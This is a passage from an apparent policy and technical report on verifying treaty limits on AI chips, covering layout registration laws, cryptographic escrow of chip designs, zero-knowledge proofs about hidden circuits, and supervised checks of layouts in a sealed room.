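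Under the revision, whether a license is needed depends more on the designer's nationality and less on the chip. Two companies could send a foundry identical layouts, and one of them would need a license because of where its parent company is. This may be reasonable for a government trying to keep chips from a rival. It would not work in an agreement between the United States and China, because neither country would accept a test that treated its own companies as less trustworthy than the other's.

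### Registering a layout as intellectual property

Layout registration, by contrast, is meant to protect designers from copying. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives the owner of a "mask work" (roughly, the set of patterns that make up a chip's layers) exclusive rights to it for ten years. The protection lapses unless the owner applies to register the mask work with the US Copyright Office within two years of the chip's first commercial use. The owner may register earlier, but the Act does not require anyone to file before manufacture, or at all.

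For a chip already on the market, the Copyright Office's regulations require four finished chips and a picture of every layer. The pictures can be plastic overlay sheets, plots or photographs, but they must fit into a letter-size file and be magnified at least 20 times and enough to reveal the basic circuitry. These demands were workable in the 1980s. On a 5-nanometre process, the wires can be about 30 nanometres apart. Magnified 20 times, that gap is 600 nanometres, which is still far too small to see. Any modern deposit would have to be a data file, because a plot of Tern that showed the same gap as a tenth of a millimetre would be more than 80 metres on each side.

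The secrecy provisions are more useful to a verifier. If the chip is on the market, the owner can withhold up to two layers in every five as trade secrets and deposit "identifying portions" instead. These can be a printout of the layer's design data or a picture with the sensitive areas blocked out, provided that more is visible than hidden. If the chip is not yet in commercial use, the owner can withhold any layer on similar terms and does not have to deposit chips. The regulations therefore protect secrets more before a product's release, when competitors cannot yet buy the chip and take it apart.

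China's rules contain something close to escrow. Under its 2001 regulations, the exclusive right to a layout design exists only after registration with the national intellectual property office. Applicants submit copies or drawings of the layout, plus four sample chips if the design is already in commercial use. If the design is not yet in commercial use, they can mark up to half of the layout's area as confidential and submit the drawings of the layers concerned in a separate sealed folder. Nobody may consult the confidential part except in infringement suits or administrative proceedings. The public can ask to see the remaining drawings on paper, but electronic copies are as restricted as the sealed folder.

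The European Union's 1986 directive on semiconductor topographies, the European term for layouts, lets each member country decide whether designers have to register layouts and deposit material. Countries that require a deposit must keep any trade secrets in it from the public, although a court can order disclosure to the parties in a dispute. The United Kingdom has no register and protects layouts automatically. Members of the World Trade Organization have to protect layouts under its intellectual property agreement, so the legal idea that a layout can have an owner is already familiar almost everywhere that has a fab.

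A verifier could copy China's sealed folder and Europe's limited opening by court order. Both show that governments can write rules under which an office holds part of a chip layout and almost nobody looks at it. But being allowed to hide half the layout will not satisfy a designer of AI accelerators that would not show a rival any of it. The folder also holds readable drawings, so the designer has to trust the office, which under a treaty might include staff from a hostile country.

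Registries can also handle large numbers of designs. China's intellectual property office reported issuing about 13,000 layout certificates in 2021, while a single leading process has only a few dozen designs in progress. But its examiners were only checking that each application was in order. Neither they nor their American counterparts test how fast a chip runs or compare the drawings with chips from a production line. A close comparison normally happens only when an owner sues someone for copying, and it tests whether two layouts are alike, not whether the owner described its own chip truthfully.

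This works because owners have little reason to lie. A company that deposits the wrong layout weakens its own case against a copier. Under an AI agreement the incentives are reversed, because a false deposit could hide a forbidden chip. So even if someone measured the rate of false filings in the layout registries and found it was low, that would be almost no evidence that declarations under an agreement would be honest.

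### How they compare with a tape-out declaration

| | US foundry rule | Layout registration | Tape-out declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attests | Designer, foundry or OSAT | Owner of the layout | Designer, with a separate filing by the foundry |
| Who sees the layout | Foundry or OSAT, if it counts transistors from the file | Registry staff, except for withheld parts; in China also the public | Verifier, if an agreed event opens the deposit |
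| When | Before export, with quarterly reports afterwards | Up to two years after first commercial use | Before the foundry makes masks |
| Who checks | Foundry or OSAT; BIS vets companies | Registry checks the application; a court may compare layouts | Verifier, by testing chips and opening some deposits |
| If nobody files | The foundry must treat the chip as controlled | The designer gets no protection, or loses it | The foundry may not make the masks |

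The foundry rule has the more serious gap in coverage because it applies only to chip exports. A company could make and package an accelerator in Arizona and install it in Texas without triggering the presumption. An export control doesn't need to cover chips that stay in the United States, but a treaty limiting AI chips would have to count them.

BIS could still bring the rule much closer to a tape-out declaration without new technology. It already decides which designers to approve, and it could make approval conditional on filing a form before each mask order and depositing a commitment to the layout. When a suspicious chip turned up, the committee could then check that record instead of relying on a datasheet written by the company under suspicion. The register would cover only foundries that obey US law, which leaves out plants in China. The Chinese government would also have little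 reason to believe a register kept by the US Commerce Department alone.

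## How can a design be deposited without being shown?

A designer who wants more protection than China's sealed folder offers has three options: give the full file to a custodian, encrypt the file and divide the key among several parties, or keep the file and deposit only a commitment.

| Form of escrow | Who holds the layout | Whom the designer has to trust | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
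| Full file with a custodian | Custodian | The custodian, not to leak it | The custodian, to keep it and hand it over |
| Encrypted file with a divided key | Verifier or custodian, in unreadable form | The key holders, not to combine their shares in secret | The key holders, to cooperate; the designer, to have encrypted the right file |
| Commitment only | Designer | Nobody | The designer, to keep the file and hand it over |

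### Leaving the file with someone else

Technology companies already deposit material with custodians. EscrowTech's *Technology Escrow Services* describes a three-party agreement in which the owner of a technology deposits material with a neutral company, and a customer gets access if a listed event occurs, such as the owner's bankruptcy. The firm accepts hardware design files as well as source code. Layout files are large but can be stored. Morey-Chaisemartin (2008), of the layout-software company Xyalis, wrote that layout files in the GDSII format often exceeded 20 gigabytes and that mask houses had reported files of up to 200 gigabytes.

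The main problem is that a single break-in, or one bribed employee, could expose every chip on the register. Intelligence agencies would have a strong reason to try either. A government might accept that risk if the custodian were one of its own agencies, but probably not if staff from a rival country worked there.

Encryption reduces this risk. In the running example, Alder would encrypt the layout of its accelerator, Tern, before giving it to the verifier. It would then split the key using secret sharing, a standard technique that lets a chosen number of holders rebuild a key while any smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose the United States, China and a neutral body each hold a share. If any two can rebuild the key, neither government can block an opening alone, but two holders could read the file in secret. If rebuilding it takes all three shares, each government has a veto, as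 it would under the consensus rule in the MIRI draft treaty.

Until someone rebuilds the key, nobody can tell whether the encrypted file contains Tern's layout or random numbers. A commitment to the unencrypted layout doesn't solve this by itself, because Alder could commit to the wrong file too. Alder should encrypt each part of the layout under a separate key, so that opening one part doesn't expose the whole chip. The encryption has to hold for as long as the design is valuable, because anyone who copies the file today can keep it and wait for a way to decrypt it.

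### What a commitment does

If Alder deposits only a commitment, the layout never leaves Alder and its foundry, Westmark. Alder runs the layout file and a random number through a hash function, an algorithm that turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Alder deposits the result, C = H(r, m), where H is the hash function, r the random number and m the layout. To open the commitment, Alder hands over r and m, and the verifier recomputes C.

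*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) gives the two properties that a commitment needs. It is hiding if nobody can work out the committed data m from the commitment C, and binding if the depositor cannot later present a different m that matches the same C.

Binding matters most to the verifier. A dishonest designer would try to prepare two layouts with the same hash, one harmless and one forbidden, and later show whichever suited it. With a sound 256-bit hash function, finding such a pair takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any computer can make. But hash functions can weaken with age. Researchers eventually produced two PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A register's rules should therefore let the verifier demand new commitments under a newer function before the old one fails.

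Hiding a design depends on the random number hashed with it. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical country that has 300 missile silos and promises to keep 200 of them empty. The country publishes a hash for each empty silo without saying which silo it stands for. If it hashed only the silo names, anyone could hash all 300 names and see which ones matched, so it adds a random number to each name first. The example uses ten-digit numbers, which are too short for real use because a modern graphics card can try every combination, about three trillion hashes, in minutes. A 256-bit random number would make the search infeasible.

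Nobody could guess a whole chip layout this way, but parts of it are easy to guess. For example, a form might list one of only three possible versions of a security block. A rival that had licensed the same memory block for the same process would already have its exact geometry and could check whether Tern contained it.

The parties would also have to agree on a hash function. Perry's system assumes that the United States and Russia each fear a hidden weakness in the other's standard, so it applies one function from each country and joins the results. A US–Chinese register could pair SHA-256 with China's SM3. Joining two hashes preserves binding if either function is sound, but that isn't enough to preserve hiding, because one hash can't conceal information about the layout that the other leaks. More elaborate ways of combining hash functions protect both properties.

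### Opening one part of a chip

If Alder made a single hash of the whole file, it would have to reveal all of Tern to prove anything about one corner of it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, solved the same problem for nuclear weapons. The United States wanted North Korea to list all its nuclear sites at the start of talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a set of targets if the talks failed. Under their scheme, North Korea would first commit to the complete list, then reveal it one site at a time.

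The scheme uses a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. A grid of 151,200 points covers the map of North Korea, and each point has its own "leaf" at the bottom of the tree. The leaf holds a commitment to the details of the site at that point, or to a statement that no site is there. The country hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one short hash remains at the top. It publishes only this top hash. To reveal one site later, it provides the site's details and the hashes needed to recalculate the path from that leaf to the top.

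The same structure would suit a chip, although Philippe and colleagues did not propose this. Suppose Tern has 80 layers and Alder divides each into 1,000 tiles, making 80,000 leaves. Sixteen rounds of pairing can handle at most 65,536 leaves, so the tree needs 17 levels. To open one tile, Alder supplies the tile's geometry, its random number and 17 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 544 bytes.

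The tiles in this example are large, each covering 0.6 square millimetres and 60 million transistors on average. Smaller tiles would add very little overhead. With a million tiles per layer, each would cover about 60,000 transistors, and an opening would need 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. Tile size is limited mainly by the need for experts to understand what they see, since a very small tile may show only wires that begin and end outside it.

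If Alder groups the leaves by layer, the tree contains one hash for each layer, and these can serve as the separate layer commitments on Tern's declaration. An amendment to two layers would change only those two hashes and the ones above them. To read a circuit, the verifier needs the same tile on all 80 layers. Since the layer hashes are already on the declaration, checking each tile takes only 10 more hashes, or about 26 kilobytes of hashes for all 80 tiles.

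Every tile needs its own random number. Chips are repetitive, and two identical memory tiles would otherwise have identical hashes, so anyone who saw the leaves could work out where the memory was. Alder doesn't have to store 80,000 random numbers, because in Perry's system each country derives its numbers from one secret key. Revealing one number gives away nothing about the others. If Alder lost the key, it couldn't open any of its tiles.

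### Revealing a tile in stages

Philippe and colleagues also divide the information about each site into levels. The outer message gives basic facts, such as the type of facility, and contains the hash of an inner message that lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material there. A country can therefore reveal that a site is a storage depot while keeping its contents secret until an inspection.

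For Tern, the outer message could give the tile's position, the kind of circuit it belongs to and the owner of any licensed block. The inner message would contain the geometry. An expert looking for the security block could open the outer messages to find it, then ask for the geometry of only the tiles that contain it. The outer message's labels are only Alder's claims until someone looks at the geometry. The inner message also needs its own random number, because opening the outer message exposes the inner hash, and a rival could otherwise test guesses at the geometry against that hash.

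In the nuclear scheme, inspectors add a second random number to each outer message, which proves that the country made the commitment after receiving that number. This matters for an arsenal because weapons move and an old list may be wrong. A chip layout doesn't go out of date in the same way. A verifier would care more about the latest possible date of the commitment, because the commitment has to exist before Westmark makes the masks.

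An independent time-stamping service can provide that proof. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (Kahng and Liu, 2026) uses one to protect designers against theft. The designer hides a watermark in the layout, for instance in the left-to-right order of neighbouring cells, and registers a time-stamped commitment before releasing the file. The commitment covers the watermark's secret key and an encrypted record of the watermark, not the layout itself, but a register could time-stamp layout commitments in the same way. Each amendment could also include the top hash of the previous version, as Perry's warhead records do, so that Alder could not later change its revision history.

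Because commitments reveal so little, companies could start making them before any agreement exists. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) recommend this for warheads because a country could later use the old records to show where a particular weapon came from. A chip designer that kept time-stamped commitments from 2027 could likewise document its older designs if a treaty took effect in 2030.

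### When an unknown chip turns up

Under the 2019 scheme, if the United States suspected an undeclared nuclear site, it would send North Korea the coordinates. North Korea would have to prove whether the site was in the escrow. If it was, the two sides would schedule an inspection, and if it wasn't, a special inspection would have to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives the country a reason to declare everything from the beginning.

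Suppose inspectors find an unmarked accelerator in a data centre and suspect that Alder designed it. Alder would have to give the registration number of the escrowed design. If Alder answers 417-1-0, Tern's number, the inspectors choose a tile, Alder opens it on every layer, and a laboratory compares it with the chip. How many tiles they would need to check is a sampling question. If Alder cannot produce a matching deposit, the inspectors have found an undeclared design and can demand access to Alder's files and the foundry's.

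Alder must not be able to choose or predict the tile. In Patton and Podvig's scheme, the country selects a silo using random numbers that the University of Chile publishes every minute, and the verifier could select tiles the same way. Their scheme also has to guard against a country listing the same empty silo twice. Tern's tree doesn't have this problem because each position on the chip has exactly one leaf.

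The nuclear procedure depends on coordinates, and a chip has none. North Korea is clearly responsible for explaining a site on its territory, but Alder could deny that the chip is its own, as could every other designer the inspectors asked. One remedy, proposed by Bloom and colleagues, is to use the masks to print a hash on every chip, either as a pattern in an unused area or as a small register that a tester can read from a pin. They estimate that the fuller version would take 936 transistors per mask, which is negligible on a chip with 60 billion. If the printed value were the top hash of the deposit, inspectors could trace any chip to its file, although the hash could not cover the small area where it is printed. A dishonest foundry could still print Tern's hash on a different chip, but the inspectors would then open Tern's deposit and see that the chip didn't match.

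The nuclear tree can also prove that a site is absent, because even empty grid points have leaves. An ordinary chip register doesn't need such proofs, because the verifier can search all the forms. They would be useful if a government kept its own register of military chips and published only the top hash. Die size could then replace the coordinates. Lithography machines can print dies of up to about 26 by 33 millimetres, so steps of 10 micrometres would give about 8.6 million possible sizes for each process. Inspectors could measure an unknown chip and ask the government to open the leaf for that size, while the rest of the register stayed hidden.

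### The same layout in a different file

All of this assumes the verifier can recompute a hash from the same data Alder used. Foundries already make simple checks of this kind. In *From design to tape-out in SCL 180nm CMOS integrated circuit fabrication technology* (2019), the designer computes a checksum for the GDSII file, and the foundry uses it to verify the file it receives. The OASIS format also has an optional checksum. These checksums catch accidental damage but don't protect against cheating, because it is easy to construct two different files with the same checksum.

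A secure hash has the opposite problem, since it changes even when the chip does not. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault (2018), in *Layout-database file control*, explain that opening a GDSII file in a design tool and saving it again changes the hash, because the file records its creation date. The format also lets software list cells in any order and start a polygon at any corner. One program may store a wire as a line with a width, and another as a set of trapezoids, so two companies could hold the same layout and get unrelated hashes.

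One solution is to hash the layout's shapes instead of the file. Software merges the overlapping polygons on each layer, keeps only the outline and lists its corners in a fixed order. It then divides the layer into windows and computes a SHA-256 or SHA-3 hash for each. Together, the hashes form a signature that should be the same whether the layout is in GDSII, OASIS or a mask-writing format. If two layouts differ, comparing their signatures shows which layer and window to examine.

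The windows could serve as the tiles in Tern's tree. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault don't mention adding random numbers, which are unnecessary when two partners are only looking for mistakes. In an escrow, each window would need its own random number.

Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault work for Xyalis, which sells layout software and holds a patent in this area, Beisser, Benzakour and colleagues (2021), *Device and method for comparing geometric files*. Their article reports no tests. They suggest an open standard with fair-use terms for the patent. An agreement would need something like this, since governments would be reluctant to make every chip designer depend on one vendor. Another company, Oasis Tooling, has an older patent for checking the integrity and origin of individual cells, Chapman and Grebinski (2012), *Methods and devices for independent evaluation of cell integrity, changes and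 origin*.

The standard would also have to be extremely precise, because a conversion that moved one corner by a nanometre would break the match for that window. Diagonal shapes that cross the edge of a window are likely to cause mismatches, because the cut may fall between points on the file's coordinate grid and two programs may round it differently.

Even with a perfect standard, a signature would not survive all of mask data preparation, because optical proximity correction changes the outlines. A signature of the corrected layout should survive the later fracturing into simple polygons, provided that the standard adjusts for scale and ignores the mask's barcodes and identifiers. Such a standard would help fill a gap in Bloom and colleagues' scheme, which uses a "geometric digest" of the mask shapes but does not specify how to compute it.

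A watermark tolerates small changes much better than a hash. Kahng and Liu's test counts how many of the hidden marks are still present, so weakening the evidence would require disturbing much of the layout. But watermarking protects an honest owner against a thief, whereas a verifier may suspect the owner. Alder, as the owner, could put its watermark in any number of different chips.

### Which version to deposit

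The merged layout is the best choice for the main deposit. It shows every block in the form the finished chip should have, and it changes only when someone revises the design. Comparing Alder's own file with a finished chip would fail wherever the file lacked a licensed block. The corrected layout would match the chip less closely and reveal the foundry's correction methods.

The layout contains the geometry of other companies' blocks, so Alder may not be free to deposit it without their consent. The masks are also made from the layout in a later step, so a foundry could deposit one layout and make the masks from another.

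For that reason, the mask shop should commit to the mask-writer data as well. If the verifier had doubts about a chip, it could have both commitments opened for the same tile, and an expert could compare the two using the Freescale engineers' subtraction method. The expert would see Westmark's corrections only for that tile.

### False files and missing files

A commitment proves that Alder has not changed its file since the deposit, but not that the file describes Tern or even a working chip. Alder could commit to the layout of an old phone processor, and every hash would still match. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which is about secure areas inside processors, treats the match between a chip and its design as a separate problem and lists microscope imaging among the possible approaches. Cryptographic proofs can establish facts about a hidden file's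 contents, but they cannot show that a particular chip was made from it.

Perry's system has the same weakness, since it relies on the warhead databases that the United States and Russia already keep. The paper argues that these are probably accurate, because a country that falsified its own records could lose track of its weapons, and if it kept a second, fake database, foreign intelligence might notice inconsistencies. The argument is weaker for chips. Westmark needs an accurate layout to make working masks, but it could keep a false one as well, which would take only some disk space and wouldn't need the constant updates that a fake warhead database would need to stay plausible.

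The other weakness is that nobody can rebuild a layout from a hash, so without Alder's file the verifier has only a 32-byte hash and cannot inspect the design. The penalty for a missing file would deter Alder from withholding it only if that penalty were at least as severe as the one for whatever the file would have revealed. The foundry's copy would not help if Alder and Westmark were cheating together.

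The verifier could check from time to time that Alder still has the file by asking it to open a random tile. It would have to ask for the tile's geometry, not just hashes. The complete hash tree for 80,000 tiles takes up only about 5 megabytes, so Alder could keep the tree, delete the layout and still answer every request for a hash.

An encrypted copy with a divided key would be more reliable, because the verifier could open it without Alder's help. The designs that matter most under an AI agreement could have both a commitment for routine checks and an encrypted copy for cases where the designer will not or cannot cooperate. The verifier could occasionally open random tiles from the encrypted copy to check whether it matched the commitment. For most other chips, a commitment and a copy at the foundry would probably be enough.

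## Can a verifier check a design it is not allowed to read?

Escrow keeps a design secret only until someone opens the file, and then the verifier sees the actual layout. Alder might prefer to prove a fact about its accelerator, Tern, without showing any of the layout. It could supply a cryptographic proof, or it could let software that both sides have agreed on examine the layout in a sealed room and print only the answers.

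### Four kinds of question

The difficulty depends on what the verifier asks, and questions about size and count are the easiest. Software can measure Tern's die and count its transistors from the polygons without working out what any circuit does. The US foundry rule already relies on such counts.

If a required block is standard, software can check whether it is present by searching for its exact shapes. Alternatively, Alder could open the tiles that contain it, since a standard block is not Alder's secret. If each designer builds its own version, the software has to recognise what the circuit does.

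Showing that a forbidden function is absent is much harder than showing that a required block is present. The forbidden circuit could be anywhere, so the check has to cover the whole chip, and it needs a definition of the function that a designer can't evade by drawing the circuit differently. Checking a required block often involves proving an absence too, because the verifier has to rule out any path around the block.

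Finally, the verifier may ask whether Tern is equivalent to a design it has already approved. If the layouts are identical, comparing their hashes is enough. If Alder has re-optimised the circuit, the layouts may differ almost everywhere, and the verifier needs to know that both versions give the same outputs for every input.

### Testing a hidden circuit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a hidden object has a stated property, while revealing nothing else except some agreed leakage. Most research on such proofs for circuits addresses a commercial problem in which a buyer wants to know that a licensed block works before paying for it, but the seller won't show the block until the buyer has paid.

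*Pythia* (Mouris and Tsoutsos, 2020) lets the buyer test a circuit block without seeing its design. The seller turns the design into a netlist, and the buyer chooses the test inputs. The seller simulates the hidden netlist gate by gate, using a simulator whose code both sides know, and proves that the simulator ran correctly and produced the stated outputs. The simulator also computes a keyed digest of the netlist, so the buyer can tell whether every test used the same circuit.

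They tried this on a standard set of small circuits from 1985, the largest of which had about 3,600 wires. Even with 748 gigabytes of memory, proving more than 650 gates at once was impractical, so they split the circuits into pieces and linked the pieces with digests.

In *Privacy-preserving functional IP verification utilizing fully homomorphic encryption*, Konstantinou, Keliris and Maniatakos (2015) encrypt the test inputs instead. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. Mouris and Tsoutsos object that this hides the data but not the type of each gate, so the design can still leak to whoever runs the tests. A register would need to hide the gates, because they are what Alder is keeping secret.

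Both methods show only how the circuit behaves on the inputs someone tried. Suppose Tern contains a hidden circuit that disables the security block when a particular 64-bit number arrives. A random test has one chance in 18 quintillion of hitting that number. At a billion tests a second, trying every number would take about 585 years.

*zk-Sherlock* (Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, 2022) looks for signs of such a trigger by measuring how often each signal in the hidden netlist switches during the tests. A signal that almost never switches might belong to a trigger, but it might also belong to a harmless circuit that is rarely active, such as one that handles errors. The verifier would have to look at the suspicious circuits to tell the difference.

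### Proving that two circuits always agree

*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) replaces the tests with a proof that covers every input. The paper's system, ZK-CEC, compares a hidden circuit with a public specification, which can be a table of correct outputs or an unoptimised version of the circuit.

The designer first joins the two circuits into a comparison circuit. Both receive the same inputs, and an XOR gate for each pair of corresponding outputs gives 1 if they differ. An OR gate combines the XOR results, so the final output is 1 exactly when at least one pair differs. The designer then has to prove that no input makes the final output 1.

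Software translates every gate into short logical statements called clauses. An AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and output *c* becomes three clauses: "*a* or not *c*", "*b* or not *c*", and "not *a* or not *b* or *c*". One more clause states that the final output is 1. If the two circuits always agree, the clauses cannot all be true, and the software can derive a contradiction. It repeatedly takes one clause that contains some *x* and another that contains "not *x*", removes both, and joins what is left. For example, "*x* or *a*" and "not *x* or *b*" give "*a* or *b*". When nothing is left, the software has reached the contradiction. The designer commits to all the clauses, and the verifier uses the commitments to check each step without reading the clauses.

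A dishonest designer could plant a contradiction in the hidden circuit's clauses, such as "*x*" and "not *x*". The derivation would then succeed whatever the circuit did. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues require the designer to prove that the hidden clauses can all be true at once, and that the hidden circuit shares only its inputs and outputs with the public part. The verifier also checks that the public clauses match the specification.

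The verifier learns the number of clauses, the size of the largest one, the length of the derivation and the total number of terms. From these figures it can estimate the number of gates. A seller might be happy to advertise a low gate count, and Tern's declaration gives a transistor count anyway. But a rival learns more from the size of a single block than from a total for the whole chip.

Shen and colleagues tested the system on a few dozen small circuits. The largest by number of clauses was the S-box, a substitution step in the AES cipher.

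| Circuit | Clauses | Proving time | With shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit multiplier | 246 | 53 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5-bit multiplier | 436 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 6-bit multiplier | 683 | 69 minutes | 24 minutes |
| AES S-box | 700 | 83 minutes | 29 minutes |

The shortcut merges steps of the derivation, which reveals something about its structure. By Shen and colleagues' formula, a verifier trying to reconstruct the rest for a 4-bit adder would still face more than 10<sup>136</sup> possible arrangements. Their paper reports a speed-up of up to 2.88 times, though the highest figure in its results table is 2.84.

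The S-box has roughly 200 gates, judging by the number of variables in its clauses, or perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 transistors. An accelerator with about 80 billion transistors has at least 40 million times as many. Proving time also grows much faster than circuit size. Each extra bit made the multiplier take eight to ten times as long to prove. A common 16-bit number format needs an 11-bit multiplier. If each further bit increased the proving time ninefold, proving one such multiplier would take nearly three years, even with the shortcut. The computer would probably run out of memory first, as happened with the larger circuits that Shen and colleagues tried.

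They suggest dividing big designs into modules and proving each one separately. This would suit an accelerator, which repeats the same multiplier many thousands of times. But Alder would also have to prove that the modules are connected correctly, and it would need a public specification for each module. Together, those specifications could describe much of how Tern works.

ZK-CEC also covers only the logic, not the layout that Alder sends to its foundry, Westmark. Alder could prove that a harmless netlist meets the specification and then send Westmark the polygons for a different design. To rule this out, Alder would have to prove that the polygons behind its registered commitment form exactly that netlist. That proof would have to cover recognizing every transistor and wire in a file of many gigabytes, and ZK-CEC does not include it.

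### Proving a single property

A verifier may only need to check one property of a design, such as that no input can switch off the security block, rather than full equivalence. Liu, Judson and colleagues (2026), in *BlindMarket*, built a system to check such properties. The designer converts the circuit into clauses, and the verifier does the same with its question. Their computers then search jointly, on scrambled data, for an input that breaks the property. Both sides learn only whether such an input exists, so the designer doesn't learn what the verifier asked.

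The largest of their 13 designs was a memory controller with a planted flaw that wrongly puts the flash memory to sleep when a certain value is written to one register. Searching the full design, which had 5,183 variables, took 3.19 million seconds, or 37 days. The designer can shorten the search by first removing all the logic that cannot affect the signal being checked, which left 268 variables and cut the time to 294 seconds. But the designer then has to know which signal the verifier is interested in.

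BlindMarket would be risky under a treaty because it assumes that both sides follow the protocol. Alder could remove the backdoor along with the irrelevant logic, or submit a clean circuit in place of the real one. ZK-CEC is much stricter because it assumes that either side may cheat. BlindMarket's checks also cover only a fixed number of clock cycles, one to seven in the tests, so they would miss a trigger that activates after a million cycles.

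*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) removes the time limit by proving that a secret system will behave as specified however long it runs. Within two hours, the prototype can handle about 4,000 states for any kind of system, or about 2 million if simple linear rules describe the system. A circuit with only 21 bits of memory has about 2 million states, and a chip like Tern would hold many millions of bits.

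### Agreed software in a sealed room

The supervised route avoids most of this overhead because the software reads the layout directly. Nobody appears to have published a full procedure for chip layouts, but one could work as follows.

Alder brings Tern's layout to a guarded room with no network connection. A computer that both sides have examined recomputes the layout's hash and compares it with the registered commitment. Agreed software then extracts the netlist from the polygons, counts the transistors, checks for the security block and prints a slip with the results. Both sides read the slip before it leaves the room, and afterwards they destroy the drives that held the layout. Because the software starts from the deposited polygons, Alder can't substitute a harmless netlist.

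Chip companies already run extraction software before tape-out to check that a layout matches its netlist. But the software needs the foundry's rules for recognising a transistor, so Westmark would have to bring some of its own secrets into the room.

Scher and Thiergart propose a similar facility for checking AI training, a "mutually trusted data center" where a verifier re-runs part of a declared workload. They call this "a tall order". Checking layouts should be easier because it takes only a few machines for a short time.

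The computer could also stay at Alder's office if it had a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that runs only approved code. *Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis* (2021) describes this arrangement for checking confidential software. The sealed area issues a measurement that shows which analysis program ran, and a regulator can compare it with a list of approved programs. *Sealed Computation* (2019) adds a separate phase in which another party checks both the software and the machine before anyone loads secret data. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that the sealed areas on existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced government. A guarded room is less convenient, but its security doesn't depend on one chip company's product.

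### What could go wrong with the software

The best extraction tools come from a few companies, mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, that keep their source code secret. A Chinese designer would have good reason to worry about what else an American program might do with its layout. Both governments would need to read the source code, or commission a simpler program whose code they could read.

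Open tools exist for the later stages, such as the free program described in *HAL* (2025), which searches a netlist for additions, subtractions, counters and common ciphers. But a netlist extracted from a layout has lost the designers' names and groupings. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, calls it a "sea of gates" and describes four steps for interpreting one: dividing it into parts, identifying the modules, recovering the algorithms and making sense of the whole. *CRESS* (2026) adds that this work is exploratory and depends strongly on the chip. An expert can follow a hunch, but agreed software can run only searches written in advance. Alder would know those searches and could design a circuit that they miss.

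A narrow search, such as counting arithmetic units, could still be useful. Suppose each of Tern's units does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.5 gigahertz. Tern then needs about 233,000 units to reach its declared 700 trillion operations per second. If the software found twice as many, the declared ceiling would be doubtful. *ReVEAL* (2025) describes a way to recognise the structure of a heavily optimised multiplier by comparing it with a library of verified ones. The method starts with a multiplier that someone has already isolated, so the software would first have to find all the multipliers among the chip's gates.

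*Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis* notes that some analysis programs can give different results when run twice on the same input. Alder could repeat the check until it passed, so the verifier should start every run itself and keep every result. A deliberately malformed layout file might also exploit a bug in the software and make it print a false answer, so the software should reject any file that departs from the agreed format.

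### What could go wrong with the computers

Whoever supplies the computer could rig it to falsify the answers or keep a copy of the layout. Arms-control researchers have the same worry about radiation detectors. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applies a technique from software security, in which testers feed many varied inputs to a system and look for differences in its responses. It also cites earlier work on building trusted instruments from vintage electronics, which are simple enough to inspect closely. A vintage processor might be able to count radiation pulses, but it could not process a modern chip layout.

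The two sides could instead run the same check on two machines, one chosen by each side, and accept an answer only if the machines agreed. One tampered machine could then block a result but couldn't forge one. This wouldn't stop either machine from secretly storing the layout, so no one should remove either machine from the room intact.

### What the answers could give away

A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal details of a design that the verifier is not allowed to read. If the verifier could choose a new threshold each time it asked whether Tern had more than a certain number of transistors, it would need only 37 answers to find the exact number for any chip with up to 100 billion. That number is already on the form, but the same method could reveal the size of a secret block. Asking whether each tile contains a multiplier would produce a map of the chip's multipliers. The agreement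 therefore has to fix the questions and how often the verifier may ask them.

A single question can also reveal too much. Berrang and colleagues warn that a specification may be so detailed that anyone could reconstruct the system from it, however secure the proof is. They leave open how to choose safe specifications. When a check fails, the program normally explains the failure with an example, which may expose part of the design. If the slip shows only "failed", the verifier can't tell a violation from a software error. It could then ask to open the relevant tiles under the escrow rules.

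### What each route can answer today

| Question | Cryptographic proof | Sealed room |
|---|---|---|
| Size and count | Gate counts for small circuits; nobody has shown it for a full layout | Yes, with existing software |
| Presence of a required block | Only for very small blocks, and only in a netlist | Yes for a standard layout; less reliably for a designer's own version |
| Absence of a forbidden function | Narrow properties of small circuits | Only for functions that the agreed searches can recognise |
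| Equivalence to an approved design | Circuits of a few hundred gates | Yes for identical layouts; probably for modest revisions |

These are judgements about feasibility, since no one has run either kind of check on a commercial accelerator for a treaty. The sealed room is best at checking equivalence when Alder has revised an approved design. Most of the circuit will closely match the approved version, and companies routinely use software to compare versions of their own chips. A completely new design that does the same job would be far harder to compare.

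Cryptographic proofs will not soon match the speed of a check in the sealed room. Shen and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 2,500 times compared with ordinary software, and Liu and colleagues' largest example ran about 84,000 times slower than the version without privacy. At those speeds, a check that took one day in the sealed room would take between 7 and 230 years. For now, the proofs are best suited to small, critical circuits with a public specification, such as a cipher component inside the security block.

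Neither route can give a general assurance that a chip contains nothing forbidden. An agreement would be easier to verify if it limited things software can count, such as transistors or multipliers of a defined type, rather than banning a purpose such as "AI training", which no program can read from a layout.

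## Whose secrets are in the file, and who would have to consent?

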